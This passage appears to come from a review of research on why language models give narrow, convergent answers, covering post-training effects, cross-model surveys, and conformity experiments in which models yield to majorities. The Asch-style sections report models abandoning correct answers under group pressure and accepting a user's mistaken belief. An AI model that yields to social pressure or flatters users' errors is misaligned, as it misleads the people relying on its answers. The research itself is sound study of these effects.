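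Without a penalty, training can change these proportions even when the rewards are equal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that the model's internal score for an answer then changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability multiplied by its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward). If two answers earn the same above-average reward, the score of the more common one therefore rises faster.

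For example, suppose a model answers "after" 56% of the time, answers "before" 24% of the time and fails to answer 20% of the time, so "after" makes up the usual 70% of its real answers. Training gives either real answer a reward of 1 and a failure 0. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, their equation implies that "after" makes up about 88% of the real answers, although both answers always received the same reward. If every response had received the same reward from the start, all the advantages would have been zero and nothing would have changed. The calculation assumes idealised training that continuously adjusts the probabilities of complete answers.

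### Which stage narrows the answers?

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so none of these effects can directly explain why Parikh found the largest change at this stage. It uses the same loss as the original training, but on example answers instead of general text. A model that minimized this loss perfectly would match the frequencies in those examples.

Other researchers disagree about how much variety this stage removes. Mingyi Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimisation reduced it, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026). For 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers sampled after post-training had the same meaning.

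Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, place the change earlier in training. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages increased the similarity only modestly. The comparison didn't include base models, so it doesn't show how much variety fine-tuning had removed.

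The best explanation for the disagreement is that the answer depends on the training data, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) argues. The paper compares 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 built from the same base model. The Think version learned to reason from examples by two other AI models. The Instruct version learned to answer directly from a broader set of sources. A third group had only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning in the models' answers, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

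| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the loss of variety in the Think version, but preference optimisation also played a large part in the Instruct version. The Instruct figures are harder to interpret because its developers started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. Further supervised fine-tuning on more varied examples restored about 40% of the lost variety. So supervised fine-tuning can narrow or widen a model's answers, depending on the examples and the model it starts from.

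The last row also shows that reward training doesn't have to remove much variety in practice, whatever it would do if continued indefinitely. However, the rewards in these versions came from specific tasks such as mathematics and coding, so they would not have reflected raters' preference for familiar-sounding text.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, just 38% of the reduction remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on instructions with strict format requirements. Their measure can't show whether the surviving answers were the ones that the base model or its training text favoured.

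### Did fine-tuning create the favourites?

Fortier and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences the base model already has, but does not introduce new ones. To test this, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When they asked the model for metaphors about these five subjects, it had a clear favourite image for four of them, and none of those images appeared in the 30 metaphors.

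Next, they added one metaphor for each subject to the training examples. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers when it was already the model's most common image for that subject, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model's most common answer was still that time is a river.

However, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it to the model. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can introduce new preferences, though they need more examples than old ones. Assistants' training sets are also far larger than this one and can repeat an idea many times. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring pairing of the name Elias with a lighthouse in AI fiction to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

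Parikh found another likely case. When he told OLMo 3.1 to pick any word, the base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common choice, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after preference optimisation and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and a simulated random-word tool in those examples returns it more often than any other word. The link between the fine-tuning data and the model's preference is only a correlation.

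Parikh's results for the 96 categories fit Fortier and colleagues' account better, since the base model usually ranked the favourite first. A study by Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), which Parikh summarises, also fits that account better. They tested models on generating random outputs, and they describe supervised fine-tuning as settling on a pattern already present in the base model and preference optimisation as then making smaller adjustments within that pattern.

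Fortier and colleagues also produced similar convergence in base models without fine-tuning. When they had the base version of Llama 3.1 continue the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, it compared time to a river in 87% of continuations. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of continuations. The researchers conclude that the convergence was already latent in the base models.

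Base models could produce this result without exaggerating the majority. "Sure! Happy to help." is a typical chatbot opening, and recent collections of web text probably contain many chatbot answers. If chatbots usually compare time to a river or a thief, a base model that matches frequencies will do the same after such an opening and remain more varied in other contexts. The baseline should then be text that resembles the prompt, as in the earlier example of lay and expert writers. The researchers also excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, which would have made the favourites slightly more common. They did not analyse the training text in detail, and in a preliminary check they found that an image's frequency there was not enough to predict convergence.

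Imitation and rewards may also combine to narrow a model's answers. Many of the example answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3 came from other assistants, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which had already gone through post-training themselves. If rewards had narrowed those assistants' answers, a new model could acquire the narrowness during supervised fine-tuning by imitating them accurately. The largest change would then appear at a stage without rewards, even though rewards in the earlier assistants' training had caused it. None of these experiments tested this explanation, but it would reconcile the typicality bias with the results from Parikh's checkpoints.

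### When models are too varied

If supervised fine-tuning makes a model match its examples, training a narrow model on varied human examples should make it more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this by dividing the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two human answers match. The ratio is above 1 when the model is less varied than people and below 1 when it is more varied. For the tea writers, the human chance is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A model with an exponent of 2 would have a chance of about 74%, for a ratio of 1.27.

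This ratio measures variety, not agreement with the majority. A model that answered "before" 70% of the time would have a perfect ratio of 1 even though most people gave the other answer. Its KL divergence from the human answers would still be large. The paper proves that the difference between the two matching chances cannot exceed the square root of that divergence, so a model with a divergence of 0.01 can be off by at most 10 percentage points. As a model learns the human distribution more accurately, its variety must therefore approach the human level.

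Before that point, the error can go in either direction. Noise in training makes models less varied on average. Suppose two copies of a model learn from different small samples, and one gives "after" 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their average is the correct 70%, and two answers from a model at 70% would match 58% of the time. But two answers from the same copy match 68% of the time for the first copy and 52% for the second, which averages 60%. Starting from a model that spreads its probability too widely can have the opposite effect. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on an artificial language were too varied when they had seen the least data, and most became too narrow with more.

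The researchers also tested four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Before further fine-tuning, three of the four were too narrow, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level, but a little fine-tuning on human answers made it much narrower, with a ratio of 2.2 on one survey. After about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

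On programming problems, the Gemma models again started out less varied than people, but both Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied than people's accepted solutions. All four had already been through their developers' post-training, so post-training does not always leave a model less varied than people. Fine-tuning on human programs moved the typical ratios towards 1, making the Gemma models more varied and the Qwen models less so.

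## Surveys of deployed models

Developers of commercial assistants seldom publish their training text or checkpoints, so outsiders mostly have to study these models by asking them questions. When surveys put the same questions to dozens of models, the models often give the same answers, even when many others would be acceptable. Conformist transmission could produce this agreement if the shared answers were already the most common ones in human text. But models can also agree on an answer that few people would give, such as the name Elara.

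### One-word answers

The survey with the most models is *The One-Word Census*, from which Parikh took the favourite answers for his checkpoint experiment. It covers 105 models, released by more than twenty developers over five years. Most of the models answered with one word in each of 96 categories, eight times per category, in separate conversations. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. Answers were most evenly spread for virtues, where the most common one, "honesty", made up only 23%. When Parikh asked the models to pick a word, without giving a category, 46% of their answers were "serendipity".

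The models still agreed when Parikh removed the one-word limit. "Oak" came first in 95% of the replies about trees. The limit had more effect on people's names. The painter the models named most often was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

To compare individual models, Parikh calculated how surprising each one's answers were, given the answers of all the others. The *surprisal* of an answer, in bits, is

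−log₂((c + 1) / (N + V))

where c is the number of times other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers in the category. Adding 1 to c keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers, of which 790 were "oak" and 20 were "maple", and there were 10 different answers in all. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits, and "maple" scores −log₂(21/842), or 5.3 bits. A model that answers "oak" seven times and "maple" once averages 0.74 bits. A tree that no other model named would score about 9.7 bits.

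Averaged over all categories, scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. A model would score 1.00 if each of its answers made up 50% of the other models' answers, and 5.30 if each made up 2.5%. Mainstream assistants from the large developers generally scored lowest. Lightly post-trained models and models tuned to play characters scored highest, but often only because their answers varied more. For example, WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 to 0.94 when Parikh requested a temperature of 0. Claude Fable 5 gave unusual answers more consistently, naming gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese.

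The score measures agreement with other models, not with people.

### Are the favourites common in human writing?

Parikh compared the models' answers with how often the same words occur in large collections of text. Picking among those answers in proportion to word frequency would produce the models' most common answer 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time. That answer was the most frequent word in text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the gap is weaker evidence of strong conformist transmission than it appears on its own. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that the models picked.

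Amplifying word frequency can't produce this pattern, because no positive exponent in the power rule can put "carrot" ahead of "potato". Within a category, models did tend to give more frequent words more often, so frequency had some influence, but it seldom determined the most common answer.

Word frequency is a poor baseline for measuring conformist transmission, though. Most people who write "potato" are discussing food, not giving an example of a vegetable. If "carrot" is the most common example when writers do give one, the models could be matching or exaggerating that majority. Parikh did not have counts of such examples, and outsiders cannot count them for a commercial model whose training text is secret.

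His second comparison is closer to the models' task. It uses a study published in 2004 in which American students listed members of various categories, 20 of which matched his. Counting only the first item on each student's list, each group's most common answer made up an average of 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

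| Category | Answer | Share of students | Share of models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 31% | 95% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Fruit | Orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Country | United States | 66% | 0.2% |

The result for oak is what a conformist learner would produce from the students' answers, but the result for the United States is the opposite. An exponent of 2 would have raised its share from 66% to at least 79%. The students were naming their own country, which an assistant can't do. Even without such special cases, the models and the students often had different favourites. Parikh had the full range of students' answers for 14 categories, and the most common answer was the same in only 5 of them. The models' second choice of fruit was mango, far ahead of orange, which was the students' second choice.

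The models are therefore much less varied than these students, but they are not simply exaggerating the students' majorities. The students' answers are also an imperfect stand-in for human writing, because the students all came from one country, answered about two decades before most of the models, and were listing as many examples as they could.

The models even agreed on their second choices. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. A shared ranking sharpened by a high exponent would have this effect. If three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the second makes up 60% of what remains after removing the first. Raising each share to the fourth power (k = 4) increases that figure to 84%. The models' apparent ranking matches neither word frequency nor the students' answers. Parikh's checkpoint experiment suggests that much of it comes from the original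 training, since base models usually ranked the favourite first.

### Newer models and reasoning

If better prediction led to more agreement, newer models should have lower surprisal. In the GPT series, it fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude models followed the same trend through Opus 4.5 and its immediate successors, but the later Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored between 1.67 and 1.98. Some other recent Claude models stayed near 1.3. DeepSeek's scores showed no clear trend.

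Across these six series, newer models tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.27. But some series start with a large model and end with a smaller, cheaper one, as Gemini does with 2.5 Pro and 3.6 Flash. When Parikh compared only models of the same class, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Newer models also differ from older ones in their training text and post-training, so even a clear trend would not show that better prediction caused it.

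Two DeepSeek models show that agreement can change a lot without a new base model. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, and V3.2, which was trained further from the same base model, scored 3.23. Some of that difference was in how widely the models sampled, since it narrowed to about half a bit when Parikh requested a temperature of 0.

Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. Parikh tested 25 models whose reasoning he could turn off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off. Average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the defaults and 2.10 bits without reasoning. Any tree is a correct answer, so the difference did not come from correcting mistakes. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, however, because many of the other models used as the standard were probably reasoning too.

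Some of the concentration may also come from the services that run the models rather than from the models' own probabilities. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models showed little or no reduction in variety, which suggests that the services did not apply the setting. Some services may also have failed to apply his original request for a temperature of 1 and used a lower one, which would have made the output more concentrated.

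### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Longer answers are harder to compare because two texts can express the same idea in different words. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The researchers drew their questions from 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots.

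Jiang and colleagues found that models repeated themselves and one another. When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They left open whether the repetition came from the original training text, post-training or something else.

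Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 is less impressive than it seems. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which typically have a similarity of only 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one request would easily exceed that, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

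The objection reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Even with a sampling method that is supposed to increase variety, 61% of the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also avoided embeddings by having a language model label the comparison in each metaphor. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from another 43. Weaving appeared in 3.3% of Jiang and colleagues' answers. The weaving group in the original description was therefore tiny, so the models agreed on the river even more than the description suggested. However, time was an unusually favourable example, because it was among the least varied of twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

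Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that matched human metaphors might use this one often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. In experiments by Fortier and colleagues, the base model compared time to many different things until the prompt began like a chatbot's reply, which is some indirect evidence that the river is less dominant in ordinary text than in assistants' answers.

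Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave the models 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection and a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe. They measured the difference between two models' answers as 1 minus the similarity of the answers' embeddings. On the creativity test, the average difference between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the other requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Both declines appeared in all 1,000 random selections the researchers used to keep developers with many models from dominating the result.

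This trend is clearer than the one Parikh found, but its meaning is less certain. Patel and colleagues made one embedding from each model's entire list of uses, so models whose lists had a similar format or length could have appeared to share more ideas. They recommend checking the result with other measures.

### Claims about the world

A model's habit of always naming an oak is weak evidence about how it would handle a disputed historical event or a political question, because the answer expresses no belief and is not false. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied factual claims directly. They had 27 models write about 155 subjects, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 different prompts for each. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other.

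The researchers measured the variety of claims as e raised to the power of their entropy, which is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. The tea writers' 70–30 split is equivalent to 1.84 equally common answers, and a conformist model with an exponent of 2 would reduce this to 1.54. Larger samples include more rare claims, so the researchers also adjusted the samples to make them equally complete.

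Every model's output was less varied than the top 40 Google results for the same subjects. The web pages contained the equivalent of 3,110 equally common claims per subject, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the samples of model output. Models with access to search results while writing produced considerably more varied text than the same models without it.

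The comparison doesn't show whether the models gave extra weight to the most common claims, so it can't establish conformist transmission. Wright and colleagues also measured the variety of claims and not their accuracy, so some of the missing claims may have been false.

The same caution applies to Wright and colleagues' finding that larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. They suggest that larger models memorise more and therefore give a narrower range of answers. But small models also make more factual mistakes, and each new mistake counts as another claim. The result doesn't contradict the finding by Ziems and colleagues that larger base models matched survey opinions better, because Wright and colleagues tested assistants and had no human frequencies to compare them with.

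Over time, the variety of claims increased in every family except Qwen. This is compatible with Patel and colleagues' finding, because models can become more varied individually and more alike as a group. For example, if one model always answers "after" and another always answers "before", they never agree. If their successors both give each answer half the time, each model is more varied than its predecessor, and the two now agree half the time.

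Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For subjects from five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and for no country was the reverse true. The researchers prompted the models in English, so the answers may again have followed the majority view in text that resembles the prompt, even if most people in the country concerned describe the event differently.

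### Policies and minority opinions

None of these measures shows which views become more or less common. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, studied this by comparing base and post-trained versions of eight families of open models. They asked the models 64 versions of a question about the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis, took 50 answers to each version, and sorted the proposals into 48 topics.

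Post-training increased mentions of renewable energy and made social and political approaches and alternative economic systems much rarer. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the large post-trained models as for the small base models, which would raise a base rate of 10% to about 83%. On poverty and homelessness, post-trained models similarly proposed a universal basic income more often and reforms affecting landlords less often.

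Base models are a useful baseline because they received the same prompts and are closer to the original text. But post-training can make a topic more common whether or not it was already the most common, so the increases alone don't show that models exaggerate a majority. Nuclear energy became rarer in the open models after post-training, but it appeared much more often in the four newer models the researchers also tested, including GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku. A general preference for common answers would not easily explain both results.

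The prompts' wording may also have contributed. The models were told to give a "concrete" solution in one sentence, and post-trained models follow such instructions more closely than base models do. An assistant that names solar power instead of a new economic system may simply be answering the question as asked.

When a model summarises other people's opinions, researchers know exactly how common each opinion was in the source. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans each wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from what most people believed. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

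Opinions from people who considered themselves in the minority scored lower with every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used embeddings to pick out unusual opinions, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. When they chose groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority groups' smaller size did not cause the gaps.

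The two methods identified almost entirely different people. Many who thought they were in the minority had written fairly ordinary opinions, often expressing uncertainty, while people with unusual arguments tended not to realise their arguments were unusual. The scores are imprecise, as the scoring model's ratings correlated only about 0.48 with those of human judges. The model may have underrated how well summaries covered unusual or hesitant opinions.

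Even if the measured gap is accurate, it would not show that the models exaggerated the majority. Suppose 90 of 100 people support a tariff and 10 oppose it, and a ten-sentence summary gives nine sentences to the supporters and one to the opponents. The summary matches the proportions exactly, but the opponents will find less of their reasoning in it than the supporters will. A conformist summary would give the opponents less than one sentence in ten. The study measured how well the summaries represented each person's opinion, not how much of the summary each side received.

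## Models facing a majority in the conversation

A researcher who puts a majority into the prompt knows exactly how large it is, but can seldom know the size of a majority in the training text. Most of these experiments measure social conformity. A few vary the size of the majority when the model has no reason to prefer either answer, and these can also detect conformist transmission.

### Asch's experiment with models

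When the confederates in Asch's experiment unanimously misjudged the length of a line, participants went along with them in about 37% of their answers.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, replaced the lines with written questions. Their prompt lists the answers of up to nine earlier participants, who all choose the same wrong option, and then gives the model its turn. They kept a factual question only if the model had answered it correctly when asked alone. They tested base and post-trained versions of four small models at a temperature of 0, and every model sometimes adopted the group's answer. They also tested one assistant with earlier participants who disagreed with one another. Its accuracy barely changed, so the unanimity mattered and not just the longer prompt.

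The models gave in to the majority more when they were unsure. When answering alone, a model was more confident on the questions where it never gave in. The Llama 3 assistant gave in more on subjects where it was less accurate (r = −0.78 across 57 academic and professional subjects).

In all four families, the base model yielded more than the post-trained one, although the difference was small for Mistral and Qwen2, which seldom yielded. Post-training concentrated models' answers in other experiments, so it can apparently make a model's own answers more uniform and yet make the model less responsive to other people's.

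*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 assistants on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, with six other participants answering first. The table shows how many of each model's correct answers became wrong after all six had given a wrong answer.

| Family | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 70 or 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 95.3% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 | 61.1% | 14.7% |
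| Llama 3.1 | 35.3% | 9.2% |

The larger models were much more independent, although the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version. The measure counts every change from a right answer to a wrong one, including some that random sampling would have caused without any group.

Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority. In one test, six participants had been wrong in five earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 abandoned its correct answer 69.9% of the time when all six agreed with it, and 32.6% of the time when only three did. These switches were away from the group's answer, so they reflect distrust of the group rather than conformity. The effect of dissent also varied between models. For the largest Qwen2, a single dissenter raised the error rate from about 30% to 40%.

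More recent models still yield to a majority, but how much depends on the answer the group proposes. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times at a temperature of 1. For example, one model most often described the destruction of the rainforest as "relentless". The researchers then asked each model to choose from four words, first alone and then after other participants had all chosen a word it favoured less.

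When that word was one the model had often written itself, its share rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 points with ten. The rise with ten ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A word the model had never written gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, while a word far from the favourite in meaning gained nothing. Going from five participants to ten made little difference on average.

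Experiments with these unanimous groups can't detect conformist transmission, which means copying the majority more often than its share of the group. A unanimous majority's share is 100%, and no model can copy it more often than that. Asch-style experiments instead measure how a model weighs the group's answer against the one it would have given alone.

### Prompts that reduce yielding

Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies, and both reduced yielding. *Devil's Advocate* added one participant who gave a different wrong answer. *Question Distillation* replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence stating that all the earlier participants had chosen that option. Devil's Advocate had the most effect on the models that had yielded most. A dissenting wrong answer also reduced sycophancy. With one, the Llama 3 assistant accepted a user's mistaken belief 12% of the time, down from 25%.

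Question Distillation works even though the summary contains the same evidence as the list. A reader who yielded only because several people agreed should yield just as often to the summary, so part of the effect seems to come from the repetition itself. Zhu and colleagues looked at one example of the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the prompt) and found it concentrated on the repeated answers.

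Weng and colleagues either told models to be independent thinkers or asked them to double-check their answers. Double-checking helped Llama 3 considerably. But it raised the largest Qwen2's error rate from 30.5% to 45% when the other participants had been right in earlier rounds and were now wrong, because the model often abandoned a correct answer when rechecking it.

### Copying a choice that doesn't matter

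De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave the model no evidence of its own. They assigned one meaningless opinion, such as "k", to half of 50 copies of an assistant and another, such as "z", to the rest. They then repeatedly picked one copy, showed it a list of the others' current opinions, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The copies had no memory and did not see their own previous choice.

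After an average of ten updates per copy, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had reached full agreement in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did, and Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement without reaching it. Frequency matching would also eventually make a group of 50 unanimous by chance, but it would take about 35 updates per copy on average (50 × ln 2).

To describe how the copies chose, the researchers defined m as the first opinion's share minus the second's, so a 70–30 split gives m = 0.4. The probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

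P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. At β = 0, the model chooses at random, and a higher β makes it follow the majority more closely.

Under frequency matching, the probability of adoption is ½(m + 1), a straight line with a slope of ½. The adoption curve has a slope of β/2 at an even split, so it is steeper than frequency matching there when β is above 1. The probability of adopting a small majority's opinion is then higher than that majority's share of the group.

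| Majority force β | Copies a 60% majority | Copies a 70% majority | Copies a 90% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 59.9% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 83.2% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.8% |

Near an even split, β equals the conformity exponent k. For larger majorities, β slightly overstates k because the curve never quite reaches 100%. At β = 2, the probability that a model joins a majority of more than about 98% is slightly lower than the majority's share.

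A majority force of 1 is also the point at which a large group starts to favour one opinion instead of hovering around an even split. Full agreement within a reasonable time requires a stronger force, about ½ ln N for a group of N copies, or 1.96 for a group of 50. In most models the force weakened as the group grew. By the ½ ln N criterion, full agreement was possible in groups of up to about 30 copies of Llama 3 70B, 80 of GPT-4o and 1,000 of GPT-4 Turbo.

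So the stronger models were conformist in the strict sense, at least towards a list in the prompt. The experiments used a temperature of 0.2, and De Marzo and colleagues found no substantial difference when they repeated the test at 0.6 and 1. This suggests that the low temperature didn't produce the result by itself. If a model's own probabilities had matched the list exactly, a temperature of 0.2 would have raised them to the fifth power, and β would have fallen from about 5 to 1 when the temperature was raised to 1. The model was probably almost certain of its answer for each particular list, with most of the variation coming from the random names and the order of the entries.

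An inability to count does not explain why weaker models failed. When asked for the more frequent letter in nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Prompt wording affected some models more than others. Two of the five versions gave a very different curve for Llama 3 70B.

More capable models tended to coordinate larger groups, but the ten models were all assistants from three developers and differed in post-training as well as ability, so the trend may not show that better prediction brings conformity. People can also be this conformist. The choices of the majority-following students in Zürich correspond to a β of about 2.7 for a 60% majority and about 1.7 for an 80% majority.

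### When the majority contradicts the model's preference

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of real positions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Models have preferences about these, so the researchers added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

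A positive h biases the model toward the first position, as an extra majority for that position would. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, a group that starts on the other side can stay there. At β = 2, h must be below about 0.27 for this to happen. A model with h = 0.2 chooses the first position 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, yet if nearly all the others start on the opposite side, the group settles with about 94% still there. With h = 0.3, the model chooses the first position 77% of the time at an even split, and a group that starts on the opposite side moves to the first position.

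Groups of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 90% started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. On energy, the groups always returned to favouring renewables, even from a large majority for fossil fuels. The formula implied that a majority against the model's preferred position could persist for more than 60% of the pairs of positions with Gemma, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a ChatGPT model. Simulations that started with 95% of the group on the opposing side largely confirmed the predicted boundary.

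Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect on a group's position. When 35 agents with fixed positions joined a group of 50, the group adopted a new position about gender and kept it after those agents left. For renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

The paper describes these groups as individually aligned but collectively misaligned, meaning that a group holds the position opposite to the one it reaches from an even start. That position need not be harmful or false, since the pairs of positions tested include cats and dogs. The experimenters pushed the groups into these positions by supplying the opposing majority or the stubborn agents. The experiment shows that testing one copy alone may not predict what a group of copies will say.

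Larger models in the same family tended to have a stronger majority force, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. This doesn't contradict the finding by Weng and colleagues that larger models were more independent. Their questions had correct answers that a capable model could work out and use to resist the majority, whereas a choice between arbitrary letters has no correct answer.

### Agreement without an initial majority

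Groups can also become uniform when no agent sees the overall majority. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulates a game in which random pairs of agents each name one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. The simulation takes the agents' choices from the probabilities of four language models.

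GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of it settled on "African" in 59.9%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs, respectively. Early chance often decides the outcome in small groups, but it averages out in large ones, where a slight bias in how the model responds to past encounters decides the outcome. This bias can run against the model's initial preference. For example, Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more copies favoured "gay".

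This resembles the Edinburgh Zoo experiment, in which a preference could make writing dominant without conformist bias. Uniformity in the naming game is therefore weak evidence of conformist transmission, especially since the game rewards agents for matching their partners. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

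*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares agreement among language-model agents with agreement in 100 real group discussions. The groups had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one agent for each person, gave it that person's initial answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

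The raw comparison exaggerates the difference, because about a fifth of the people never posted a message and their old answers counted against consensus. Among the 45 groups in which everybody spoke, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6% for the same model in reasoning mode.

Groups that agreed were often wrong. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning groups agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

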